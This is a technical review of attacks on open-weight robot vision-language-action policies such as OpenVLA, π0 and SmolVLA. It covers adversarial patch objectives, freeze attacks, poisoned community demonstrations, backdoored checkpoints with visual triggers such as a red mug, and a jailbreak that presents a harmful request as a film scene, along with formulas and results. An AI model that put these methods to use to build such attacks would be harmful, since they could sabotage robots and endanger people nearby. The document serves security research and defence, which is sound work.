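# Adversarial, backdoor and jailbreak research on open-weight robot policies

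## How open robot policies work and where they can be attacked

A robot policy is a learned function that turns what a robot observes into its next movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Google's RT-2 established this approach in 2023. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) recounts that RT-2's developers further trained a 55-billion-parameter vision-language model, which had already learned from images and text, to output robot actions as text tokens. Google has not released RT-2's weights (its trained parameters), but several later developers have published theirs, so anyone can download, run and alter those models and compute their gradients.

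Security researchers can therefore compute attacks directly on the model that moves the robot. They have concentrated on four kinds:

- adversarial patches, image regions optimised to disturb the model whenever they are in view;
- poisoned demonstrations, recordings that teach a policy the wrong behaviour;
- backdoored checkpoints, saved copies of a model that misbehave only when a particular trigger is present;
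- jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to carry out a request it was trained to refuse.

The literature is still small. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey the security of robots and other agents built on large pretrained models. They collected 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026, but caution that such counts measure research attention, not how often attacks happen.

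### One control step

Suppose an arm on a kitchen table has the instruction "put the carrot in the pot", and that it runs OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter open model. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes its training on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations and tests it on very similar chores, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. One control step goes like this:

1. A camera takes a single picture of the table, which the software scales to 224 × 224 pixels. The model gets no earlier pictures.
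2. Two vision encoders process the picture. Each produces 256 vectors, one per small square of the image, and the software joins the two sets. SigLIP contributes mostly meaning (this is a carrot) and DINOv2 mostly spatial detail (its tip points left).
3. A small network called the projector maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. From here on, a patch of carrot and the word "carrot" are the same sort of object, entries in one sequence.
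4. The language backbone, Llama 2, processes image and instruction together and outputs seven action tokens.
5. The software turns the tokens into seven numbers: a small movement along x, y and z, a small rotation about each axis, and a gripper command. Each is one degree of freedom (DoF). The arm moves.
6. The camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

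In this control loop, a wrong movement changes the next picture, so an attack's errors can pile up over a long task. But the next picture also shows where the object really is, which gives the policy a chance to correct itself, and *OpenVLA* reports that robot arms recovered from insecure grasps. A single corrupted frame may therefore do little, but a patch lying on the table appears in every frame, so the policy never gets a clean picture to correct from.

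The policy learned all this by imitation. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the usual training objective, known as behaviour cloning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ are the observations so far, $l$ is the instruction and $\theta$ are the weights. Training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, and the objective has no term for safety or for who the demonstrator was.

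### Action tokens and continuous actions

OpenVLA predicts movements as tokens, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers divided the range of each degree of freedom into 256 equal bins, excluding the most extreme 1% of training values at either end, and assigned the bins to the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. Because the model outputs an explicit probability for every bin, ordinary attacks on classifiers apply almost unchanged. However, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), who computed patches against OpenVLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007. Shifting a prediction to the next bin counts as a misclassification but barely moves the arm, so attacks on action tokens need their own objectives.

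Other policies output real numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) shows how separable the two parts are: it swaps OpenVLA's token output for a small network that predicts continuous actions. *π0* (2024), the paper on a model from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a more elaborate method, flow matching. During training the developers take a demonstrated sequence of actions $A$, draw random noise $\varepsilon$, and blend them:

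$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$$

During training, a part of the network called the action expert receives a blend of noise and a demonstrated movement, along with features from the image and instruction. It learns to predict the direction of the straight line between the noise and the demonstration. At run time it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions step by step to a usable movement. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a 450-million-parameter model, built for cheap hardware, that takes ten such steps. An attacker with the weights can still compute gradients, but has to backpropagate through all ten steps and make the attack work for whatever noise the robot draws.

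π0 and SmolVLA also predict action chunks, several future actions at once. SmolVLA's chunks hold 50. On real robots its developers had the arm execute the whole chunk before the model received another picture, and at 30 actions a second that is about 1.7 seconds of movement on the strength of one observation. In simulation they gave the same model a new picture after every action. So a simulated attack gets fifty chances to act on the model where the physical robot offers one, while on the physical robot each chance commits the arm for longer. Which effect wins is hard to tell without a trial.

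### What open weights change

The most direct benefit of open weights to an attacker is access to gradients. With the weights on a local machine, an attacker can calculate how each pixel of a patch should change to push the gripper away from its target, then repeat the calculation thousands of times. The attacker can also run unlimited trials without an operator seeing a log of them, and discard every failure before going near a robot.

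An attacker can also alter a policy's weights, which takes little computing time compared with training the model. Pretraining OpenVLA took 64 A100 data-centre processors 14 days. Low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters, adapts the model to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on one such processor, less than a thousandth of the computing time. Almost everyone who fine-tunes these models does so for honest reasons. Physical Intelligence released π0 so that anyone could fine-tune it "to their own robots and tasks", and users routinely publish the resulting models online. For example, Team UTokyo's *RSS 2026 Post-Training pi0.5 Models* offers a set of checkpoints, derived from the successor model π0.5, that the team used in a robotics challenge.

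Even a plain copy of a model requires some trust in its uploader. *pi0.5 base* is a third party's conversion of the π0.5 weights to another software format. The uploader states that the conversion modified no weights, and there is no reason to doubt this. The page lists the conversion script and its exact version, so anyone could rerun the conversion and compare the results, but the file will load whether or not anyone has checked it.

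Defenders can use the same access to search for weaknesses before an attacker does, train a model against the adversarial patches they find, and inspect what happens inside it when an attack works. Other groups can rerun a published attack on the identical checkpoint. Closed models allow much less of this. *OpenVLA* compares its model with RT-2-X, a closed successor to RT-2, but leaves RT-2-X out of the fine-tuning experiments because its interface did not support fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues chose OpenVLA as their victim partly because it was publicly available. Research leans towards open models because of this access, regardless of whether closed models are safer.

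"Open" policies also differ in what their developers release. OpenVLA's developers released weights, training code and robot data, but they built on components whose training data remain unpublished. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* supports the flow-matching part of π0.5 and notes that other components of the original work, such as subtask prediction, were never released. Testing an attack on the public part may therefore not show how the full system would behave.

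### Four points of attack

Li and colleagues sort attacks by whether they happen during training or at run time. Splitting each category in two gives four places to attack the carrot-moving arm. In order of time, they are the demonstrations and the checkpoint in training, then the scene and the instruction at run time.

Robot policies learn from recorded demonstrations, some of which come from strangers. Shukor and colleagues pretrained SmolVLA on 481 community datasets from Hugging Face, a public hub for models and data, with about 22,900 episodes in all. They filtered the datasets by robot type, number of episodes, data quality and frame coverage, but a well-recorded malicious episode could presumably meet these criteria. A poisoner might upload recordings in which the arm sets the carrot down beside the pot instead of in it whenever a certain cloth lies on the table. Anyone who trained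 a policy on those recordings could then teach it this behavior, without the poisoner ever having access to the model.

In a **checkpoint** attack, the attacker trains the policy and gives the user the result. *BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in VLAs, assumes an adversary who has the released weights and can change the training data, loss function and optimisation, but not the model's architecture or deployment. One of its triggers is a red mug. In the running example, the user downloads a "carrot" policy, tests it for a week and finds it excellent, but the arm strays from its intended path when someone leaves a red mug near the pot.

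A patch attacker changes only the scene, by placing a computed pattern where the robot's camera will pick it up. The user's checkpoint is genuine and the training data is clean.

An attacker, who may be the robot's own user, can also work through the wording of the instruction. Strictly speaking, a jailbreak gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, and OpenVLA's robot training includes no refusals. Its training loss covers only action tokens, so it responds to a harmful instruction with arm movements, as it does to a harmless one, whether or not those movements are accurate. Jailbreaks matter for robots in which a conversational language model plans the task and passes steps to other software. Such a planner might refuse to tip a hot pot over someone but comply when the request is presented as a film scene.

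A backdoor trigger, such as a mug, is easy to confuse with an adversarial patch because both are objects that disrupt the robot's behavior when they come into view. If the user replaces the downloaded checkpoint with the developer's original, the mug no longer has this effect, but a patch computed on the original still works. Poisoning and backdoors also overlap, since poisoned training data can implant a backdoor, but it can also just make a policy worse in general.

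Liu and colleagues classify attacks by which part of the system the attacker corrupts first. A backdoor therefore belongs to the supply chain even when its trigger is visual. A harder case to classify is a written note on the table that tells the robot to do something else. If the model reads the note correctly but wrongly treats it as a command, the attack counts as entering through the meaning of the scene, and it has more in common with a jailbreak than with an adversarial patch.

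### Access levels and measures of success

An attacker with white-box access has the full model, one with grey-box access has part of it, and one with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. For example, an attacker has grey-box access if they know that a closed robot uses PaliGemma, the open vision-language model inside π0, but lack the rest of its weights. Black-box access is also realistic, since OpenVLA and SmolVLA both come with software for running the policy on a remote server that sends actions to the robot. An attacker without the target's weights can build the attack on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target, and hope that it also works on the target.

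The label "white-box" covers attackers with very different amounts of power. Wang and colleagues use the model's weights to compute an adversarial patch without changing them, while the attacker in *BadVLA* controls how the victim's model is trained.

Success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its assigned task, and failure rate is the rest. Both depend on how trials are scored. In simulation, Shukor and colleagues count a task as done or not done, but on real robots they give half a point for grasping a cube and half for placing it. If an attack let the arm grasp the cube but not place it, the trial would score 50% under the real-robot scoring and zero under the simulation scoring.

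Failure rates also don't measure how far the arm strayed. Wang and colleagues measure this with the normalised action discrepancy, which divides the error in each action component by the largest possible error for that component, then averages the results. If the correct sideways movement is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the attacked model outputs −0.4, the error is 0.6 out of a possible 1.2, or 50%.

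Attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that count as a win for the attacker, causes the most trouble, because authors define a win differently. For an untargeted attack it is enough that the robot fails. For a targeted attack the robot has to do what the attacker chose. *BadVLA* uses a composite:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{SR_{w}}{\widehat{SR}_{w}}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)$$

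$SR$ is the backdoored model's success rate with ($w$) and without ($w/o$) the trigger, and the hats mark a clean model's rates under the same conditions. The ASR is high when the backdoored model fails with the trigger but performs normally without it. In one test, the clean model succeeded 96.7% of the time in both conditions, while the backdoored model succeeded 95.0% of the time without the trigger and 0% with it, for an ASR of 98.2%. This measures how reliably the trigger made the robot fail its task, but not what the arm did instead. For jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues argue that a model's agreement to a harmful request is not enough to count as a successful attack, and that evaluators should follow the effect through to the final state of the environment.

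### Test beds and the policies now in use

Most of the simulated results use LIBERO, a suite of table-top tasks for a Franka Panda arm, divided into four groups of ten (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). BridgeData V2 contains real recordings of 60,096 trajectories across 24 environments and 13 skills, such as grasping and placing. Developers commonly use a small WidowX arm to test policies trained on this data.

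Clean performance on LIBERO varies widely. Shukor and colleagues list OpenVLA at 53.7% on the Long tasks, so it fails nearly half the time without any attack. *BadVLA* reports a 96.7% clean baseline on the same tasks for an OpenVLA variant, presumably one with different fine-tuning. A failure rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was attacked. With ten trials per task, a score on one group of tasks comes from 100 runs, so sampling error alone is about five percentage points for scores near 50%.

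Newer models have also appeared since the first attacks. Version 0.7.0 of Hugging Face's *LeRobot*, a widely used open robotics library, dates from November 2026 and supports π0, π0.5, SmolVLA, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2, X-VLA and WALL-OSS, among others, but not OpenVLA. This list shows which models developers can easily run, but not how many robots run them. *Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK* does report trials of GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2 and two other recent models on a physical arm.

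Many newer policies, including GR00T N1.7, EO-1 and EVO1, attach a flow-matching head to a vision-language backbone, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts most backbones between 2 and 4 billion parameters, smaller than OpenVLA's, and repeatedly names the same few open families. Wang and colleagues and the *BadVLA* study both worked mainly on OpenVLA variants, so their findings apply most directly to that model. Experiments are needed to determine how far they extend to policies with continuous outputs and long action chunks.

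## Simulated attacks that make a robot fail its task

An attacker's easiest goal is to stop the robot from doing its job. Wang and colleagues (ICCV, a computer-vision conference, October 2025) were among the first to define what such an attack on a VLA should optimise, and later groups use their methods as the standard comparison. They pasted a computed patch covering about 5% of the image into OpenVLA's simulated camera view and counted how often the arm still finished its task.

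### Three objectives for a patch

Because OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins for each DoF, an attacker can treat it as a classifier and alter the picture until the model picks any bin except the right one. If $F$ gives the model's probabilities, $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ the patch and $y$ the correct bin, this misclassification attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(F(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

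Cross-entropy (CE) is low when the correct bin has a high probability, so minimising negative CE drives probability away from that bin. The loss doesn't depend on where the probability goes, so a shift to the next bin, which barely changes the arm's movement, can lower the loss as much as a shift to a distant bin.

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote three objectives that account for the size or direction of the movement. Their discrepancy attack targets the end of the range farthest from the correct action. If the correct value is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the target is −1, which is 1.2 away, rather than 1, which is only 0.8 away.

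The obstacle is that the robot executes the single most probable bin. A tiny change to the patch usually leaves the same bin on top, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues replace the executed action with a "soft" action, the average of all bin values $v_b$ weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde{y} = \sum_{b} F(x+\delta)_b \, v_b$$

Suppose the model puts 70% on 0.2 and 30% on −1. The robot still moves by 0.2, but the soft action is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.16, and it falls smoothly as the patch shifts more probability towards −1. The loss is the squared distance between the soft action and the far end of the range, summed over the attacked components $I$:

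$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i \in I}\left(\tilde{y}_i - y_i^{\text{far}}\right)^2$$

The direction attack treats movement along x, y and z as one arrow in space. With $y$ for the correct arrow and $\hat{y}$ for the attacked one, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat{y}\cdot y}{\|\hat{y}\|\,\|y\|} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat{y}-y\|_2}\right]$$

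The left-hand term is lowest when the arm moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the right-hand term shrinks as the two arrows move apart. Wang and colleagues caused the most failures when they weighted direction more heavily than distance.

In the chosen-value attack, the attacker picks a target bin $y_T$ and trains the patch to make the model predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(F(x+\delta),\, y_T)\right]$$

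An attack with a target of 0 for movement along x, for instance, stops the arm from moving along x. It fixes only one number in each command, and making the arm carry out a different task would require much more control.

A printed patch rarely faces the camera squarely, so during optimisation the researchers apply a random shear ($s_x$, $s_y$) and rotation ($\theta$) at each step:

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & s_y \\ s_x & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix}$$

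A pattern that works under thousands of such distortions should depend less on the exact viewing angle. In the simulated tests, the researchers left the patch undistorted and put it in a fixed place where it didn't cover anything the robot needed, so the failure rates don't measure how much the distortions help.

### What the objectives add

Wang and colleagues score each movement by its normalised action discrepancy (NAD), the average error as a share of the largest possible one. With $a_i$ for the model's output and $a_i^*$ for the correct value, it is

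$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|a_i - a_i^*|}{\max\left(|a_i^*-a_{\min}|,\ |a_i^*-a_{\max}|\right)}$$

For a correct value of 0.2, an output one bin away scores only about 0.6%.

They tested the patches on four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one LIBERO task group, with 500 runs per group. A run counted as a failure if the arm had not finished the task by the time limit. They computed one set of patches on the version trained for the Long tasks, and another on the base OpenVLA model using real recordings from BridgeData V2. They call the second set-up "physical", but these tests of its patches were also run only in simulation.

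| Patch | Attacked movement | Average failure (patch from Long version) | NAD (patch from Long version) | Failure on Object / Goal (patch from base model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | – | 11.6% / 20.8% |
| Random noise | – | 28.3% | – | 14.8% / 21.0% |
| Misclassification | x | 99.8% | 14.1% | 60.8% / 64.8% |
| Misclassification | x, y, z | 99.5% | 11.4% | 56.4% / 80.0% |
| Discrepancy | x | 99.8% | 21.0% | 98.8% / 92.6% |
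| Discrepancy | x, y, z | 100% | 17.9% | 100% / 100% |
| Direction | x, y, z | 89.7% | 14.5% | 57.0% / 57.2% |

The random-noise patch adds about five percentage points to the normal failure rate, so nearly all of the effect comes from the optimisation and little from having an odd-looking square in the picture.

The misclassification attack was expected to be weak, but with a patch from the Long version it makes the robot fail 99.5% to 99.8% of the time, so no other objective can do much better. The concern that it would only shift actions into neighbouring bins mostly doesn't apply here. For a correct value of 0.2, an NAD of 14.1% would mean an error of about 0.17, which is more than twenty bins.

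The discrepancy attack has two advantages. Its movements are further from the correct ones (an NAD of 21.0% instead of 14.1%), although the task fails either way. It also loses much less effectiveness when the attacker computes the patch on the base model. On Object tasks, its failure rate is then 98.8%, compared with 60.8% for misclassification. The direction attack is harder to justify because it causes fewer failures than plain misclassification in most comparisons, although it produces chaotic movements and sometimes moves the gripper out of the camera's view.

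When Wang and colleagues used the chosen-value attack to force movement along x, y or z to 0, the robot failed more than 99% of the time. Forcing rotation about the x-axis to 0 caused failure only 67.6% of the time on average, and 37.4% on Object tasks. They explain that many of the tasks don't need this rotation. The gripper can pick up a bowl without turning about that axis, so the correct value is already near 0 and the attack changes almost nothing.

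This doesn't show that the component is safe from attack. Forcing it to a large value might well tip the bowl over, but the study tested nonzero targets only for movement along x. In that case, targets of ±0.5 and ±1 gave average failure rates between 74% and 88%, lower than the 99.5% for a target of zero.

Some of the finished patches look like robot arm joints. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models saw too few robots and camera angles in training and became biased towards such shapes. They also tested a discrepancy patch on a physical arm, where it caused failures in about 43% of trials.

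Attacks had already raised OpenVLA's failure rates in simulation to 100%, so later groups looked at other kinds of failure, other inputs and other policies.

### Making the robot freeze

Wang and colleagues' untargeted patches make the arm move wrongly. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, computes images that make it stop moving. The attacker knows the model's weights but not what instruction the user will give. The attack changes every pixel slightly, by at most 4 levels out of 255, instead of adding a patch. A sticker on the table couldn't do this, so the attacker would presumably have to alter the image data between the camera and the model.

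The attack exploits the fact that some outputs tell the robot to do nothing. In OpenVLA this is a particular action token, while in other models it is the token that ends a sequence of actions. An image that triggers this output for "pick up the carrot" may not do so for "grab the orange vegetable", so the method alternates between two searches:

1. Starting from 20 instructions, it finds the most influential word in each and swaps in a synonym if that makes freezing less likely. This produces instructions that resist the attack.
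2. It adjusts the image so that the model freezes under all of these resistant instructions at once.

As a formula, with $\epsilon$ for the pixel limit and $\mathrm{Syn}(p)$ for the rewordings of instruction $p$, this is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{p}\ \max_{p^\star \in \mathrm{Syn}(p)} \mathcal{L}\left(F(x',p^\star),\ \text{freeze}\right)$$

The synonyms soon stray from the original meaning. In one run, "scale" became "weighing machine", and a later instruction told the robot to put the bowl on a "see cable car". Nonsensical instructions may still be useful because the image must then work under a wide range of wordings.

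The attack succeeded on 95.4% of images for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA (another open model) and 59.8% for π0. On OpenVLA, computing the image for 20 randomly chosen instructions instead of one raised success from 17.0% to 92.0%. The synonym search and more varied instructions added only the last few points. The search helped more on π0, raising success from 49.1% to 59.8%.

*FreezeVLA* describes π0 as signalling the end of an action sequence with a token, but the flow-matching version of π0 outputs continuous movements. The π0 experiment probably used a variant that produces action tokens, in which case we can learn little from it about flow matching.

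Wang, Li and colleagues also counted the images from the LIBERO data that caused freezing, rather than failed runs. They argue that freezing should last because a motionless arm doesn't change the camera's view, as a moving arm often does, and so doesn't spoil the perturbation. This is plausible for still objects on a table, but less so if people or objects are moving through the scene.

They warn that an operator could mistake a frozen robot for one on standby, and that sudden inaction could be dangerous in surgery or driving. They tested neither. For a table-top arm, stopping is usually among the safer ways to fail.

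### Changing the words as well as the picture

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested a fine-tuned OpenVLA with VLA-Fool, a test suite that alters the instructions, the pictures or both.

One of its text attacks added random code to the end of the instruction and caused failures in 82.3% of runs on average. Others used gradients to choose substitute words. An unrestricted version of this search reached 79.2%, while four versions that kept the instruction readable reached 40% to 74%.

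Some of these failures are debatable. One readable version may change "red" to "blue", and another adds a negation. The study scores the robot on the original task, so a robot that correctly follows the altered instruction fails. Yan and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the new instruction differed more in meaning from the original. They interpret this as a sign of fragility, but a robot that understood its instructions would probably show the same pattern.

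Among the visual attacks, a patch on the robot's arm caused failure in every run, while a patch that imitated an object in the scene did so in about 75%. This fits the suspicion that these models depend heavily on how their own arm looks. Salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image and requires no knowledge of the model, caused failure in 84.9% of runs.

The joint attack targets the link between words and picture. Since OpenVLA's image and word vectors share one space, some image vectors should lie close to the word "carrot" in a clean run. If $p_i$ are the $N$ image vectors, $w_j$ the $M$ word vectors, and primes mark their values under attack, the attacker maximises

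$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w'_j)\right|$$

Average failure rates were 95.6% to 100%. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking this link is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. The result supports the claim that it is sufficient, but can't establish that it is necessary, which would require showing that the robot never fails while the link is intact.

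The lower figures in VLA-Fool are especially hard to interpret because its results don't include a failure rate for the unattacked model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of Long tasks without any attack. In VLA-Fool, it failed 41.5% of Long tasks with an adversarial phrase at the start of the instruction, so the phrase may have had no effect. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different step limits and perhaps different checkpoints.

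Yan and colleagues also ran only five trials per task. A group of ten tasks would therefore have 50 runs, but 50 runs can't produce a figure such as 73.81%, so it is unclear how many runs each figure is based on. The large effects are probably real, but the ranking of the weaker attacks may be unreliable.

### Commands the arm carries out badly

A policy outputs commands, which a controller and motors turn into movement. In *ExecGap*, Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a patch that pushes those commands towards directions in which the arm moves poorly.

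They identify these directions in two ways. The first uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that relates joint speeds $\dot{q}$ to the speed of the gripper $\dot{x}$:

$$\dot{x} = J\dot{q}$$

The singular vector of $J$ with the smallest singular value gives the direction in which a lot of joint movement produces very little gripper movement, as when a person with an outstretched arm tries to reach further forward. The other calculation uses each motor's torque limits to find directions in which the arm can accelerate only weakly. The patch aligns the commanded movement with a weighted combination of the two.

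ExecGap reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% in all four LIBERO task groups, but so did the older misclassification patch. Tang and colleagues therefore measured the angle between the commanded and the actual movement. On Spatial tasks, it averaged 14.8° without a patch, 21.7° under the best earlier attack and 33.7° under ExecGap. In the other groups, the average angle under ExecGap was only about one to three degrees larger than under the best earlier patch.

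Another measure compares the size of the commanded and actual movements. It is less useful because the mismatch is already about 0.98 on clean runs and rises only to about 0.99 under attack.

They also tested this directly by commanding movements of equal size in different directions from 400 robot positions. On Spatial tasks, the average angular error was 24.9° in the weak directions and 14.6° in random ones, so weak directions do matter. But simply reversing the demonstrated movement gave 22.7°, so the detailed model of the arm's body added only about two degrees of error.

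OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, still succeeded about 67% of the time under ExecGap, and π0 about 62%. Their average success rates were almost the same under the discrepancy attack. Either these policies are more robust, or the attacks didn't suit them.

### Gradients through continuous actions

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an attack that flips bits in the stored weights instead of changing the picture. The attack still needs a gradient from the action, much as attacks on the picture do, and the paper compares ways of computing it for different kinds of action output. For action tokens, the study uses the probability-weighted average of bin values, as Wang and colleagues do. For a network that outputs numbers directly, the gradient needs no special treatment. For a flow-matching policy, the method backpropagates through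 every step from noise to movement and averages the result over two or three noise samples.

The bit-flip study pushes the action in one fixed direction rather than maximising the squared distance from the model's clean output. Before the attacker has changed anything, that distance and its gradient are both zero, so the search would have no gradient to follow at the start.

Researchers can also use the flow-matching network's predictions directly. *RobustVLA* (2025) maximises π0's training loss to find the worst-case noise for its actions, and then trains the model against that noise. *UniTexture* (2026) adapts the chosen-value attack to π0.5. It sets one action component to the attacker's value at every step of an action chunk and trains an object's surface texture to steer the network's predictions towards that value.

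Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that flow-matching policies had looked robust largely because earlier attacks ignored how these policies generate movements. Their own patch, placed over the gripper, covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. They define attack success rate as the share of the clean success rate that an attack removes. On π0, this was 13.2% for the discrepancy attack and 99.8% for their patch. On π0.5, they needed a patch with four times the area and reached 99.3%.

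Tae and Lee attack only the first of the ten steps that π0 takes from noise to a finished movement, by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left\|v_\theta(A^0, o^+) - v_\theta(A^0, o)\right\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the direction the network predicts, $A^0$ is pure noise, and $o^+$ and $o$ are the observation with and without the patch. An error in the first step carries over into the remaining nine. Attacking only the first step also saves compute, because the attacker doesn't have to backpropagate through all ten.

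Attacking more steps made the patch less effective. Its average success rate fell from 99.8% with one step to 77.5% with the first three and 79.7% with the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to different steps pulling the patch's pixels in conflicting directions. The gradients for the first and last steps do point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35. But they also report that the first step's gradient agrees well with those of its immediate neighbours, so conflict between gradients doesn't easily explain why adding just two more steps lowered success by 22 points.

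The scores for earlier attacks vary with the test conditions. Tang and colleagues found that the discrepancy attack cut π0's success on Spatial tasks from 94.4% to 65.2%, a relative loss of 31%, whereas Tae and Lee measured a loss of 11.6%. Tang and colleagues used a patch covering about 5% of the picture and computed gradients differently. When Tae and Lee ran the discrepancy attack three times on π0.5, the results varied greatly, with some patches working well and others hardly at all.

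Even so, π0 and π0.5 both failed almost every time, which makes it hard to argue that continuous actions protect a policy from an attacker who has its weights.

### Failure and harm

In the five runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the patched robot closed its gripper after about four control steps, long before it reached anything. It then wandered with the gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. A robot that swings its arm across the table or never moves gets the same score.

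Wang and colleagues justify their discrepancy attack partly by arguing that larger actions usually mean more intense movement, which may be more hazardous. They did not measure forces or collisions in simulation. Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the link between action size and movement is unreliable. On Spatial tasks, the discrepancy attack reduced OpenVLA's actual movement per step to less than a third of its normal value. The arm may have been pressing against the limits of its reach, though the averages can't confirm this. Tae and Lee's patched arms, by contrast, travelled farther than unpatched ones. Readers can't tell from the failure rate or the NAD which kind of movement a person standing nearby would face.

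*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) adds an adversarial patch only after the robot has worked normally for 10 or 30 frames. In the next frame, the commanded direction usually changed by 30° to 60°. The danger of such a sudden turn could depend on where the arm is at that moment, such as in open space or beside a person's hand. The angle alone doesn't show how fast the arm was moving or what it hit.

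Real robots may also have protections outside the policy. Wang and colleagues list limits on force and speed, safety zones, and systems that detect and respond to collisions. These might stop the robot when it receives a violent command, which would still count as a failed task. To estimate harm, researchers would need to record speed, contact force and what was within the robot's reach, with such protections switched on.

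A failure rate can also leave out harm. If an arm knocks a glass off the table and then puts the carrot in the pot, the run still counts as a success when only task completion is scored.

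## Simulated attacks that choose what the robot does

Making a robot arm put a knife in the pot instead of a carrot is much harder than making it fail at its task. Suppose the task has six stages, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, and the attacker has a 30% chance of getting the movement they want at each stage. If one spoiled stage is enough to make the task fail, the robot fails in 88% of runs, but the attacker gets all six movements in less than one run in a thousand. Real stages aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the gap. Each movement also changes the next camera image, so an attacker who planned for one series of images soon faces a different one.

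Researchers call an attack "targeted" when it achieves any of these:

- forcing an action, such as no movement along x, whatever the arm is doing at the time;
- redirecting a path, so that the gripper heads for the knife rather than the carrot;
- completing a different task, so that the knife ends up in the pot.

Wang and colleagues' chosen-value patches force an action. For paths, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a score that compares the gripper's route with two reference routes, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. With $s$ for similarity, it is

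$$H = \frac{s_{\text{attacker}} - s_{\text{user}}}{s_{\text{attacker}} + s_{\text{user}}}$$

A score near 1 means that the arm followed the attacker's route, and a score near −1 means that it followed the user's. An arm that is redirected often doesn't complete the attacker's task. In one test on MolmoAct, an open VLA, the average score was −0.38 with a random-noise patch and 0.13 with an attack that matched actions. Under that attack, the arm's route was on average slightly closer to the attacker's than to the user's, but the arm finished the attacker's task in only 9.7% of runs.

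### Forcing an action with a natural-looking patch

Most adversarial patches look like coloured noise, which a person might notice on a table. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, present DURA, a method for making patches that look like ordinary pictures. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images in many small steps. DURA adds some noise to a normal picture and lets the diffusion model remove it again. After each step it nudges the picture so that the policy's output moves closer to an action the attacker chose. If $z_t$ is a compressed version of the picture with $t$ steps to go, then

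$$z_{t-1} = \mathrm{Denoise}(z_t) - s\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction in which the policy's output gets further from the chosen action, and $s$ is the step size. Denoising makes the patch look more like a natural image, while the second term moves the policy's output towards the chosen action. Before each step, DURA blends a little of an unattacked version into the patch to keep it close to the original picture. Han and colleagues optimise one patch over many camera frames and instructions, since it has to work throughout a run.

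An attacker with the weights computes $g_t$ by backpropagation. Without them, the attacker tries random variations of the patch and checks which ones bring the returned actions closer to the target. This takes about 200,000 queries per patch at the default setting, which is feasible if the policy runs on a server that accepts arbitrary images but seems impractical on somebody else's robot.

Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. Their "attack success rate" for the targeted attack counts every failed task as a success, whether or not the robot did what the attacker chose. By this measure, the white-box patches succeeded in every run on both models. The black-box patches succeeded in every run on π0-FAST and in 86.0% of runs on OpenVLA.

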